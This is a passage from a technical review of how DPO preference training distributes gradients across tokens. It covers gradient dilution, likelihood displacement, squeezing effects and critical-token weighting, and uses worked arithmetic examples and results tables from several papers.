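To learn the product itself, the network has to change how it computes $h$ from "17 × 24". The gradient for this change is $u_{408} - u_{418}$. If the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles (cosine similarity 0), their difference is 1.41 times as long as either of them. At a similarity of 0.9 it is 0.45 times as long, and at 0.99 only 0.14 times. Moving $h$ a step along the gradient closes the gap between the two logits in proportion to the square of this length, so the gap closes a hundred times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0.

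Even in a minimal pair, a small error could receive a weak penalty if the model's output vectors for the right and wrong tokens are almost the same. This seems plausible for numbers such as 408 and 418, which occur in similar contexts, but confirming it would require measuring the vectors in a particular model. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the relevant vectors would be those of 0 and 1.

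### The text after the error cancels only in part

After the number, the two answers use the same words again, but "pencils" follows 408 in one and 418 in the other. DPO raises the probability of "pencils" after 408 and lowers it after 418. If the network responded identically to both contexts, the two terms would cancel, as they do in the opening. Otherwise they don't fully cancel, and the loss penalises correct text. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, make the same argument about the correct lines that follow a faulty one in a program.

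The gradient norms bound how much this can matter. A shared token with probability $p$ in both contexts has a norm of $2(1-p)$ in each answer, while the number has a combined norm of 2. The table gives the number's share of the total, pessimistically assuming that nothing after it cancels.

| Shared tokens after the error | Each has probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 93% | 99% |
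| 50 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | 2% | 20% | 71% |

When an error comes near the start of a long answer, most of the update can go to the later text instead of the wrong token, but only if that text is hard for the model to predict. The position of the error matters more than the length of the answer.

Some of the later terms do cancel. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old language model, to label short statements as positive or negative. In two of their datasets, the answers began with the label and continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". Although the answers differed at the first word, the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses pointed in similar directions, more so when the shared ending was longer. When the answer was the label alone, the similarity soon fell below zero and stayed there. The shared endings must therefore have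 had similar gradients after both labels.

As with the output vectors, even when two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference is 45% as long as either gradient. Summed over 200 tokens, these differences could outweigh the push on the number, though they may point in different directions and offset one another.

The cancellation is likely to fail where the later text depends on the error. Suppose both answers continue with "so each of the 12 classes gets 34". This is correct if the total is 408 but not if it is 418, because 418 divided by 12 is almost 35. A model that can divide might give 34 a probability of 0.95 in the chosen response and 0.2 in the rejected one. The rejected 34 then has a norm of 1.6, nearly as large as that of the wrong total. Anyone who builds a minimal pair by changing one number in a correct solution risks creating this kind of inconsistency. When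 a model writes its own wrong solution, it more often carries the error through, which makes the later text predictable but also makes the two answers differ in more places.

A similar issue arises when the answers differ over a span of several tokens, because only the first token in the span follows the same text in both answers. If a tokeniser splits 408 and 418 into digits, the answers diverge at 0 and 1, and the final 8 is the same in both but follows different text.

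### Does gradient dilution follow?

Fodeh and colleagues study JSON records that contain labels, quoted passages and links to other records. They start from the same decomposition to argue that DPO handles pairs of almost identical answers badly.

It first removes the tokens before the divergence, because they cancel. It then sorts the rest into critical tokens, which encode the labels, passages and links scored by the test, and non-critical ones, such as brackets and field names. Critical tokens make up only about 20% of the tokens in one of the paper's two datasets and 13% in the other. After the divergence, even identical brackets and field names follow different text, so their gradients need not cancel. The paper concludes that DPO's update can go towards tokens that don't decide correctness, a problem called gradient dilution.

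The word "can" is justified, because imperfect cancellation does leave some update on the later brackets and field names. The size of that update depends more on the tokens' probabilities than on their number. Suppose 150 tokens follow the changed label in one of these lists, of which 130 are routine tokens with a probability of 0.999 and 20 are parts of labels and passages with a probability of 0.8. Before any cancellation, the routine tokens have a total norm of about 0.5, the changed label has 2, and the other labels and passages have 16. On these invented but reasonable numbers, most of the update does fall outside the changed label, mainly on other labels and passages that are correct in both answers.

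*TD-DPO* (2026), which concerns dialogues about interventions for autism, makes the broader claim that DPO misdirects gradients towards irrelevant tokens and damages well-formed text that the answers share. It proposes building pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weighting shared and differing tokens separately. However, DPO does not directly damage shared text before the first difference, and lowering a token's weight there has no effect as long as the weight is the same in both answers.

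Fodeh and colleagues also report that, during training, DPO and related methods put a visible part of the update on brackets and field names, while their own method shifts more of it to critical tokens. They show this in a heat map, without percentages, and don't specify whether they first subtracted one answer's terms from the other's. A measurement made before subtraction would include tokens whose gradients cancel.

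The categories also fit the question imperfectly. "Critical" covers every label and passage in the list, so a large critical share doesn't show that the update reached the wrong label. Some errors also depend on a token that the paper classes as formatting. For example, if the rejected response leaves out the last record, the answers diverge where it has a closing bracket and the preferred response has a comma, and that token determines whether another record follows.

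A second diagnostic in the same paper tracks how often tokens of the chosen response fall below a probability of 0.87. This happened most with critical tokens, especially early in training, and rarely with field names. A token above 0.87 has a gradient norm below 0.26, so most field names could each have contributed only a little to the effect.

### Preferred-token erosion

Fodeh and colleagues also argue that a correct token in the right answer can lose probability, because only the margin between the two answers counts and other changes can outweigh the drop. They call this preferred-token erosion and argue that rare labels are the most exposed, because the model is least sure of them.

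The arithmetic is sound, but at the first token where the two answers differ, the direct push on the correct token is always upwards, since $1 - p_{408} + p_{418}$ cannot be negative. If that token still loses probability, the cause must be the later text or another training pair, acting through shared parameters. Later correct labels can be pushed down directly, because they also appear in the rejected response and receive its penalty. Dutulescu and colleagues cite several groups, including Razin and colleagues, who saw whole chosen responses become less likely, particularly when the two answers differed in only a few tokens.

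### Testing a remedy

TAB-PO, proposed by Fodeh and colleagues, adds a second term, which they call a barrier, to the DPO loss. At each step, the barrier averages $-\log p$ over the tokens of the chosen response that have a probability below a threshold $\tau$, then multiplies the average by a weight $\lambda$. In the main experiments, $\tau = 0.87$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The barrier amounts to continued training on correct examples, restricted to the tokens that the model is unsure about.

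The barrier differs from the DPO term in two useful ways. It applies to the shared opening, because the rejected response has no barrier to cancel it. It also doesn't shrink as the margin grows, and it keeps acting on a token until that token's probability reaches 0.87. But it doesn't reduce the update to the brackets and field names, so it reduces dilution only by adding more update elsewhere.

About 40% of the rejected responses came from mistakes that experts had identified as likely. For the other 60%, the researchers took the model after ordinary supervised training, ran it on held-out texts, counted which labels it confused, and put those confusions into correct answers. They also removed records, invented records and altered links, always keeping the output in a valid format.

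The experiments used six models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds. One dataset contains messages between patients and clinicians. The other, SciERC, contains scientific texts in which a model must find terms and the relations between them. The table gives F1 scores for relations on SciERC, which are out of 100 and fall when a model misses relations or reports false ones.

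| Model | Supervised training only | With DPO | With TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.5 | 25.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 | 39.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 40.4 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.1 | 49.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO added 0.5 points and TAB-PO added 6.1. DPO slightly lowered the score of two models, while TAB-PO raised all six by at least 4 points. These large, consistent differences show that DPO, as run in these experiments, left many small errors uncorrected, but not that dilution was the reason.

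The TI-DPO baseline, which weights tokens by their estimated importance, lowered the relation score of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.0 point, possibly because its estimates were poor. DPO-Positive, which according to Fodeh and colleagues adds a correction to protect the probability of the chosen response as a whole, raised the score by 0.5 points, about as much as DPO did. Protecting the probability of the whole response was evidently not enough to match TAB-PO's gains.

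The most direct test of dilution is in an appendix, which adds extra weight to labels, passages and links in the DPO part of TAB-PO. With Llama 3.2 3B, the relation score rose from 46.7 to 47.1. On the clinical messages, the score for the finer of two label levels rose from 78.1 to 79.6. If most of the useful update were going to formatting tokens, one would expect a larger gain from shifting the weight away from them, although the barrier may already have made up for much of the loss.

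### What the barrier and the constructed errors each contribute

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, also use Llama 3.2 3B. Cutting the barrier's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the average score by about one point on each dataset. On SciERC relations, the score fell by 1.6 points to 45.0, which is still more than five points above DPO, so most of the gain remained.

Lowering the threshold did far more harm. At $\tau = 0.25$, the barrier has no effect on a correct token until its probability falls below one in four. On the clinical messages, the score for the broader labels dropped from 80.5 to 61.6, well below the model's score of 75.1 before any preference training. This fits the erosion argument better than the dilution argument, because it suggests that the DPO part of the loss was making correct tokens less likely and that the barrier normally counteracted this.

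Without its barrier, TAB-PO is DPO, so a weaker barrier should bring the results closer to DPO's. Yet plain DPO scored 74.8 on the same labels, thirteen points more than TAB-PO with the low threshold. Either a barrier that acts so late is itself harmful, or the DPO baseline had different settings or different pairs. The paper doesn't state whether the baselines used the same constructed pairs.

There is less evidence on the constructed errors. Using only the experts' rejected responses lowered the average score by 0.8 points on the clinical messages and 1.3 on SciERC. Using three rejected responses per text instead of one raised the average score by 3.1 points on the clinical messages and 0.6 on SciERC. All these runs included the barrier, so they compare ways of constructing errors but don't show how constructed errors would affect ordinary DPO.

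Two runs missing from the ablations would separate the explanations. One would train on the same pairs without the barrier, and the other would keep the barrier but drop the rejected responses. If the second run matched TAB-PO, the gain would come from extra training on uncertain tokens in correct answers, and a stronger penalty on the wrong label would contribute little.

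## Why can the correct answer lose probability as well?

Many researchers have seen DPO training make the chosen response less probable even as the loss improves. TAB-PO's barrier works against this side effect, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss on a dataset and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A model can therefore learn to avoid 418 and still become less likely to write 408.

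The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the margin. In an invented example based on the pencil problem, an update raises the logit for 408 from 4 to 4.5, leaves the logit for 418 at 2, and raises the logit for 398 from 1 to 4.

| Number | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 418 (wrong, in the rejected response) | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 398 (wrong, in neither response) | 0.04 | 0.36 |

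The number adds 0.5 to the margin, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. Yet the model now gets the product wrong about 40% of the time, up from 16%. The pair doesn't contain 398, so no term in the loss keeps its probability low.

A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be harmless. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If "Each of the 17 boxes holds 24 pencils" loses probability to another opening that also leads to 408, the model's arithmetic is no worse. Most studies track the log-probability of the whole chosen response, which doesn't distinguish this case from the one in the table.

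### One prompt and one token

Researchers had earlier attributed the fall in the correct answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, interactions between many training pairs, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They first trained the models for one epoch on the preferred words, using supervised training, and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

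| Model | Chosen word over rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
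| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The drops in the chosen word's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. The largest drop is benign because the notable gains went to the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front. The harmful drops occur when the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

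Models without the supervised stage gave similar results, as did IPO. Supervised training may make displacement worse, but displacement can happen without it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes interference between pairs as a possible cause. In its experiments, isolated DPO updates worked as intended, and complications appeared when many related pairs acted together. Interference may well add to displacement in ordinary datasets, but displacement also occurs in runs with one prompt, where there are no other pairs to interfere.

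### Why a token outside the pair can gain

All the logits at a position come from the same hidden state $h$, so changing $h$ to adjust the logits of two tokens shifts the others too. If every logit could move independently, 408 would always gain probability at the first position where the two responses in a minimal pair differ.

The update widens the gap between 408 and 418 by moving $h$ in the direction $u_{408} - u_{418}$, the difference between their output vectors. The token whose output vector points most strongly in that direction gains the most, and it need not be 408.

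The changes in the first table could arise if the output vectors were $(6,1,0)$ for 408, $(6,0,0)$ for 418 and $(0,6,1)$ for 398. All three have nearly equal lengths. The vectors for 408 and 418 are almost parallel, and subtracting the second from the first gives $(0,1,0)$. Moving $h$ half a unit in this direction raises the logit of 408 by 0.5, leaves that of 418 unchanged and raises that of 398 by 3.

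Razin and colleagues derive the general condition. With $u_+$ and $u_-$ for the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, the push on the chosen token is more strongly downwards the larger this sum is:

$$u_+ \cdot u_- \;+\; \sum_{v \neq +,-} p_v \; u_v \cdot (u_+ - u_-).$$

The first term is large if the output vectors of the two tokens point the same way. The second is large if other probable tokens have output vectors that lie along the difference between those two. When one of these other tokens gains probability, its weight $p_v$ in the sum grows, so displacement can reinforce itself for a while.

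This may also explain why the probability of "Yes" rises. The vectors for "No" and "Never" presumably share whatever marks a word as negative, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The remainder has little to do with refusing or denying. Razin and colleagues found that the difference often had a large component at right angles to the chosen word's vector.

Similar vectors do not always cause displacement. Training also adjusts the output vectors themselves, which pushes up the probability of 408 at the first divergence. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues tested words of agreement and disagreement, so it is still an open question whether numbers such as 408 and 418 behave like "No" and "Never".

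### Longer answers and the CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden states at different positions also interact. Write $h^+_k$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^-_k$ for its counterpart in the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big) - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2.$$

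A higher score predicts more displacement. The first term measures how much the hidden states of the rejected and chosen responses point in the same direction. When they do, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen response's. The second term accounts for the chosen response's own upward push. In the exact result, each product of two hidden states has a separate coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers set all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets checked.

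The derivation makes a strong simplification by treating every hidden state as a parameter that training can adjust directly, whereas a real network computes all of them with shared weights. In the simplified model, the state after "17 × 24 =" in one prompt can change without affecting the state after the same characters in another, so the theory doesn't describe how a model learns multiplication. It also covers only the instantaneous change, not a whole training run.

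To test the score, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 512 preference pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chat answers, the ranking matched the results exactly. Sets with higher scores lowered the chosen responses' log-probability more, while sets with low scores raised it. Results on a second dataset were similar.

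Normalised edit distance did not predict displacement. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. In the test on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses gained probability at almost every level of edit distance. But UltraFeedback's pairs are mostly separate answers to the same request, so even its closest pairs probably differ much more than two solutions that differ by one number.

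The CHES score also says little about a minimal pair. The first 18 hidden states of the two pencil answers are identical, because each depends only on the text before the token it predicts. Only the last four can differ, and the score reduces to

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{22} h^+_k\Big) \cdot \sum_{k=19}^{22} \big(h^-_k - h^+_k\big).$$

If the number were the last token, the score would be exactly zero whatever the two numbers were. The score is zero for the same reason in all the one-token experiments, yet the chosen word's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. The score therefore cannot detect displacement at the wrong number itself, which depends on the output vectors. At most, it reflects what happens in the text that follows.

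Length also affects the score. Over 99% of the products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and tends to raise the score. Some of the score's predictive success may come from this length effect. Razin and colleagues divided out the response lengths before using the score to select data.

### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

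The most striking evidence of harm comes from an attempt by Razin and colleagues to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to answers that complied. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model determined which was preferred.

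After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, as in the "No" over "Never" experiment but with whole answers. Both refusals lost probability, and part of it went to answers that complied.

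The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO no longer lowered the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. However, most of the low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer, which train the model directly to refuse. Filtering may therefore have helped partly by giving a clearer training signal, and not only by reducing displacement. Training only on pairs with two refusals did lower the refusal rate, which is better evidence that similar answers caused the drop.

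A correct solution and an almost correct one resemble the two refusals in that most of what they share is good. But the refusals were different texts that a reward model had ranked by overall quality, while a minimal pair has a clear error and an identical opening that cancels. The size of the effect may therefore differ.

### What the push on the rejected answer does

A second explanation starts with the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a squeezing effect that occurs even when the logits are independent. Lowering one token's probability raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most probability and many others lose probability.

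Suppose the model gives 398 a probability of 0.84, 408 a probability of 0.11 and 418 a probability of 0.04, and that only the rejected response contributes to the update at this position. A small step that lowers the probability of 418 also lowers that of 408 and raises that of 398. The log-probability of 408 falls about a third as fast as that of 418. If 408 had been the model's first choice, the same step would have raised its probability, because squeezing amplifies the model's existing preference, whether it is right or wrong.

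Squeezing grows stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely, which matches the analysis of "easy negatives" in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. It disappears at the first divergence of a minimal pair, because the updates from the two responses cancel on every logit except those of the two differing tokens. Squeezing is therefore mainly a risk when two solutions take different routes, or in the text after an error. The effect of similar output vectors can occur at the error itself.

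Ren and Sutherland tested their account on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the chosen response one token at a time and recorded the log-probability of the most probable next token at each step. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The chosen response must therefore have lost probability mainly where its token was not the model's most probable one. In a solution that is hard for the model, the correct product could be such a token.

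*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in the smallest of these models, Pythia-410M. Both responses lost log-probability while the margin grew, and the probability moved to outputs the model was already confident in.

### Is the gradient really unbalanced?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trace the problem to an imbalance between the two responses. Their "3D" stands for a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of probability to unseen answers. With $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the two whole responses and $c$ for the shared coefficient, the derivatives of the loss are

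$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{c}{\pi^+}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{c}{\pi^-}.$$

As the probability of the rejected response, $\pi^-$, approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to $\pi^-$ grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, $\pi^+$, shrinks. Yan and colleagues therefore conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to raise the probability of the chosen response.

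The formulas are right, but they exaggerate the imbalance because training adjusts parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly. A tiny probability barely changes when the parameters change, because its rate of change contains a factor of $\pi^-$, which cancels the $1/\pi^-$ in the derivative. Both responses then have the same coefficient $c$, which shrinks as the margin grows. Some imbalance remains because unlikely tokens have larger gradient norms than likely ones, but a single token's gradient norm never exceeds 2.

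Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while responses that appeared in no pair gained. If each prompt had its own logits, a chosen response in this set-up could only have gained probability. The later fall must therefore have come from weights that the prompts and responses share. This is closer to the account of Razin and colleagues than to the explanation based on the ratio of derivatives.

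*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same ratio. It gives each complete answer a single logit and assumes that changing one answer's logit barely affects the others. Under this assumption, by the paper's first theorem, DPO moves the logits of the chosen and rejected answers by equal and opposite amounts. Training on a pair could then never lower the probability of its chosen answer, so the assumption rules out the interaction between answers that displacement seems to need.

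Ma and colleagues' remedy, Balanced-DPO, gives more weight to whichever response is more probable. If the pencil answers have log-probabilities of −3.5 and −5.5, the chosen one gets a weight of 0.61 and the rejected one 0.39. The effects on their shared opening then no longer cancel, and training makes the opening more likely. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset on safe answers, Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. Ma and colleagues did not report the chosen responses' probabilities, so the gain may be unrelated to displacement.

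Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also blame the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss. In all these accounts, the push on the rejected response can do damage beyond its target, but the accounts differ on which answers gain probability. Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter over unseen answers, whereas Ren and Sutherland expect it to collect on the answer the model already rates most likely. Razin and colleagues expect it to follow the difference between output vectors, and they consider the outcome hard to predict for long answers. Yan and colleagues' network had only two unseen responses, too few to show whether probability scatters or collects. Ma and colleagues derive that DPO often overestimates unseen answers less than a balanced loss would, and they saw no clear sign of the problem in their toy experiment. Ren and Sutherland's measurements are the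 most direct evidence on language models, and they suggest that probability moves to the answers the model already rated most likely.

The accounts also have different implications for on-policy data, which are answers sampled from the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland, and Yan and colleagues, expect such data to help because the rejected responses start out more probable. But in the SORRY-Bench experiment, displacement was severe even though the refusals came from the models themselves. Sampling once before training probably protects only temporarily, since the rejected responses become unlikely as training goes on.

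### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is to reward the chosen response for its own probability as well as for its lead. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|},$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The second term is the ordinary loss of supervised training, averaged over the tokens of the chosen response. In the pencil problem, it would raise 408 at the expense of every other number, including 398.

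In a solution of 200 tokens, the added term gives each chosen token a coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. Like TAB-PO's barrier, however, it acts on the shared opening and doesn't shrink as the margin grows. At a margin of 30, DPO's coefficient has fallen to the same level.

Pang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen responses and the rest became rejected ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

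| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after supervised training on the chosen solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% |

Three further rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised the accuracy to 81.6%.

These runs include the comparison that is missing for TAB-PO. Supervised training on correct solutions gained 9.6 points, DPO gained 6.2, and the combination gained 17.5. The rejected responses were clearly useful, but they lifted the model above supervised training alone only with the added term. Under supervised training, the wrong solutions became more probable along with the right ones, probably because they share so much text. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise suggests that the push against rejected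 responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised training. Weakening that push to prevent displacement could therefore reduce this benefit.

The chosen solutions lost log-probability during training without the added term and gained it with the term. This is consistent with displacement holding DPO back but doesn't prove it, because the term also adds training on correct solutions. Plain DPO still improved on the original model even though its chosen solutions became less likely, so displacement did not cancel the benefit. Because the solutions in each pair were written separately, the experiment can't show whether probability moved from right numbers to wrong ones or from one correct wording to another.

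The fall was steeper when DPO started from a model that had already trained on the chosen solutions. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes one explanation to a later analysis by Rafailov and others. Averaged over answers that the reference model itself would write, the gain $G(y)$ equals minus a KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, so it can never be positive. After supervised training, the chosen responses resemble the reference model's typical output, so their average gain is likely to be negative too. But the right answers among the model's own samples can still gain if the wrong ones lose more, so the conclusion that *MaPPO* attributes to the analysis, that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely, is too strong.

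The added term can also weaken the penalty on the wrong answer. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports log-probabilities from the third round of training on mathematics problems. The chosen responses were 40 units higher with the term than without it (−126 against −166), but the rejected ones were 128 units higher (−222 against −350). Much of the 128-unit difference may lie in text that correct solutions also use, which would be welcome. But if it includes the wrong steps, the model has learned less about avoiding them.

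In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate further. The supervised term makes one particular refusal more likely but leaves the conflict between two similar refusals in the data. Razin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pairs with clearly distinct answers. For small errors, that would mean discarding the pairs whose answers differ least.

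*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, presents them in a planned order during training, and the paper reports better results than with either an added likelihood term or DPO-Positive. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss and tracks the chosen responses' log-probability gains throughout training. Both papers used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the first on general chat data and the second on summaries of Reddit posts. Pang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 is still the largest in which any of these studies tracked displacement. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

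## What have experiments on mathematical reasoning shown?

A program can label a mathematical solution as right or wrong by checking its final answer, but this doesn't locate the error in a wrong solution. Since 2024, several groups have tried to focus training on the error, either by locating it or by inserting one themselves. Most report only accuracy, usually on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. A few also track the probability of whole solutions. The groups' main results don't include the probability of the wrong token itself, so they provide only indirect evidence of how strongly training penalises it.

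### Finding the point of no return

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) located the critical token in a wrong solution by resampling. They cut the solution off after each token in turn and had the model complete it 64 times from there. They scored each token by the share of completions that reached the right answer. The critical token is the first one with a score of zero, provided every later token scores below 5%.

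They applied this to 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3 8B, half to GSM8K problems and half to MATH problems. All but one contained a token that met both conditions. Only 32 of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K were numbers, and 25 in MATH. The rest were words, operators and punctuation marks. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and the model did much better when it wrote "paid" instead.

Human annotators had also marked the errors in these solutions. The critical token differed from the marked error in 65 of the GSM8K solutions and 87 of the MATH ones. Even among plain calculation errors, the two differed in 57% of cases for GSM8K and 80% for MATH.

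The pencil problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has learned that 17 × 4 is 78 and writes "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 78 = 418". Once it starts splitting the product this way, nearly every completion will contain the mistake, so the critical token comes before 78. If the model had started with "Ten boxes hold 240 pencils", it might have reached 408. The critical token can also come after the error, if the model writes 78 but corrects it in a few completions. In MATH, 56 critical tokens came before the marked error and 31 came after it.

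Choices made before the marked error matter for DPO. If none of 64 completions reaches the correct answer, the model was probably very likely to go wrong by the time it reached that error. If it was also confident in one particular wrong token, the rejected response alone barely lowers that token's probability. The model may have been much less certain when it chose its approach earlier, and a penalty on that choice would then have more effect.

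The exact position of a critical token is uncertain, though. Even if 2% of completions from a token succeed, there is a 27% chance that all 64 attempts fail, so some of the tokens identified as critical are probably a little too early.

To test whether these tokens cause the failures, Lin and colleagues cut each solution just before the critical token and forbade the model to use that token next. A single completion was then right about 30% of the time, and in over 90% of cases at least one of 64 completions was right. With the critical token in place the success rate is zero, but only because they selected tokens for which it was zero. A fairer comparison would forbid a token at some other position in the same solution. The result does show that the model could still have reached the right answer in most of these solutions from just before the critical token.

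### Penalising the critical token

Resampling is too expensive for a training set. For GSM8K it took about 580,000 extra tokens per wrong solution, and for MATH about 7.6 million. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate which tokens are critical by comparing two models. They train one on the original model's correct solutions and the other on its most common kinds of wrong solution. Write $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the probabilities these two models give a token. At the setting used in the experiments, the score of a token $y_t$ in a rejected response is

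$$s_t = \frac{P_+(y_t)^2 / P_-(y_t)}{\sum_v P_+(v)^2 / P_-(v)}.$$

A low score $s_t$ means the token is typical of wrong solutions and not of correct ones. The cDPO method multiplies the coefficient of each rejected token by $1 - s_t$ and does not change the coefficients of the chosen response.

Suppose the first model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to the tokens 408, 418 and 398, and the second assigns them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The score of 418 is about 0.004, so it keeps 99.6% of its coefficient. When the two models assign the same probabilities, a token's score equals its probability $p$. A routine "24" with a probability of 0.99 in both models therefore keeps only 1% of its coefficient.

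cDPO removes most of the penalty from text that correct and wrong solutions share, without raising the coefficient on the wrong token. As with GAW-PO, training then makes the shared opening of a minimal pair more likely. The method also weights tokens poorly in two cases. An unusual but harmless word with a probability of 0.05 in both models keeps 95% of its penalty, while a mistake that both models make with a probability of 0.99 loses almost all of its penalty.

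The table compares accuracy with that of several baselines trained on the same models' own solutions. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. The likelihood term is the one Pang and colleagues proposed.

| Training | GSM8K: Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH500: Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 42.2 | 31.4 |
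| Supervised training | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 17.2 | 43.0 | 32.6 |
| DPO from the base model | 59.6 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 33.0 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 18.4 | 43.8 | 34.8 |
| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 19.6 | 45.6 | 35.0 |

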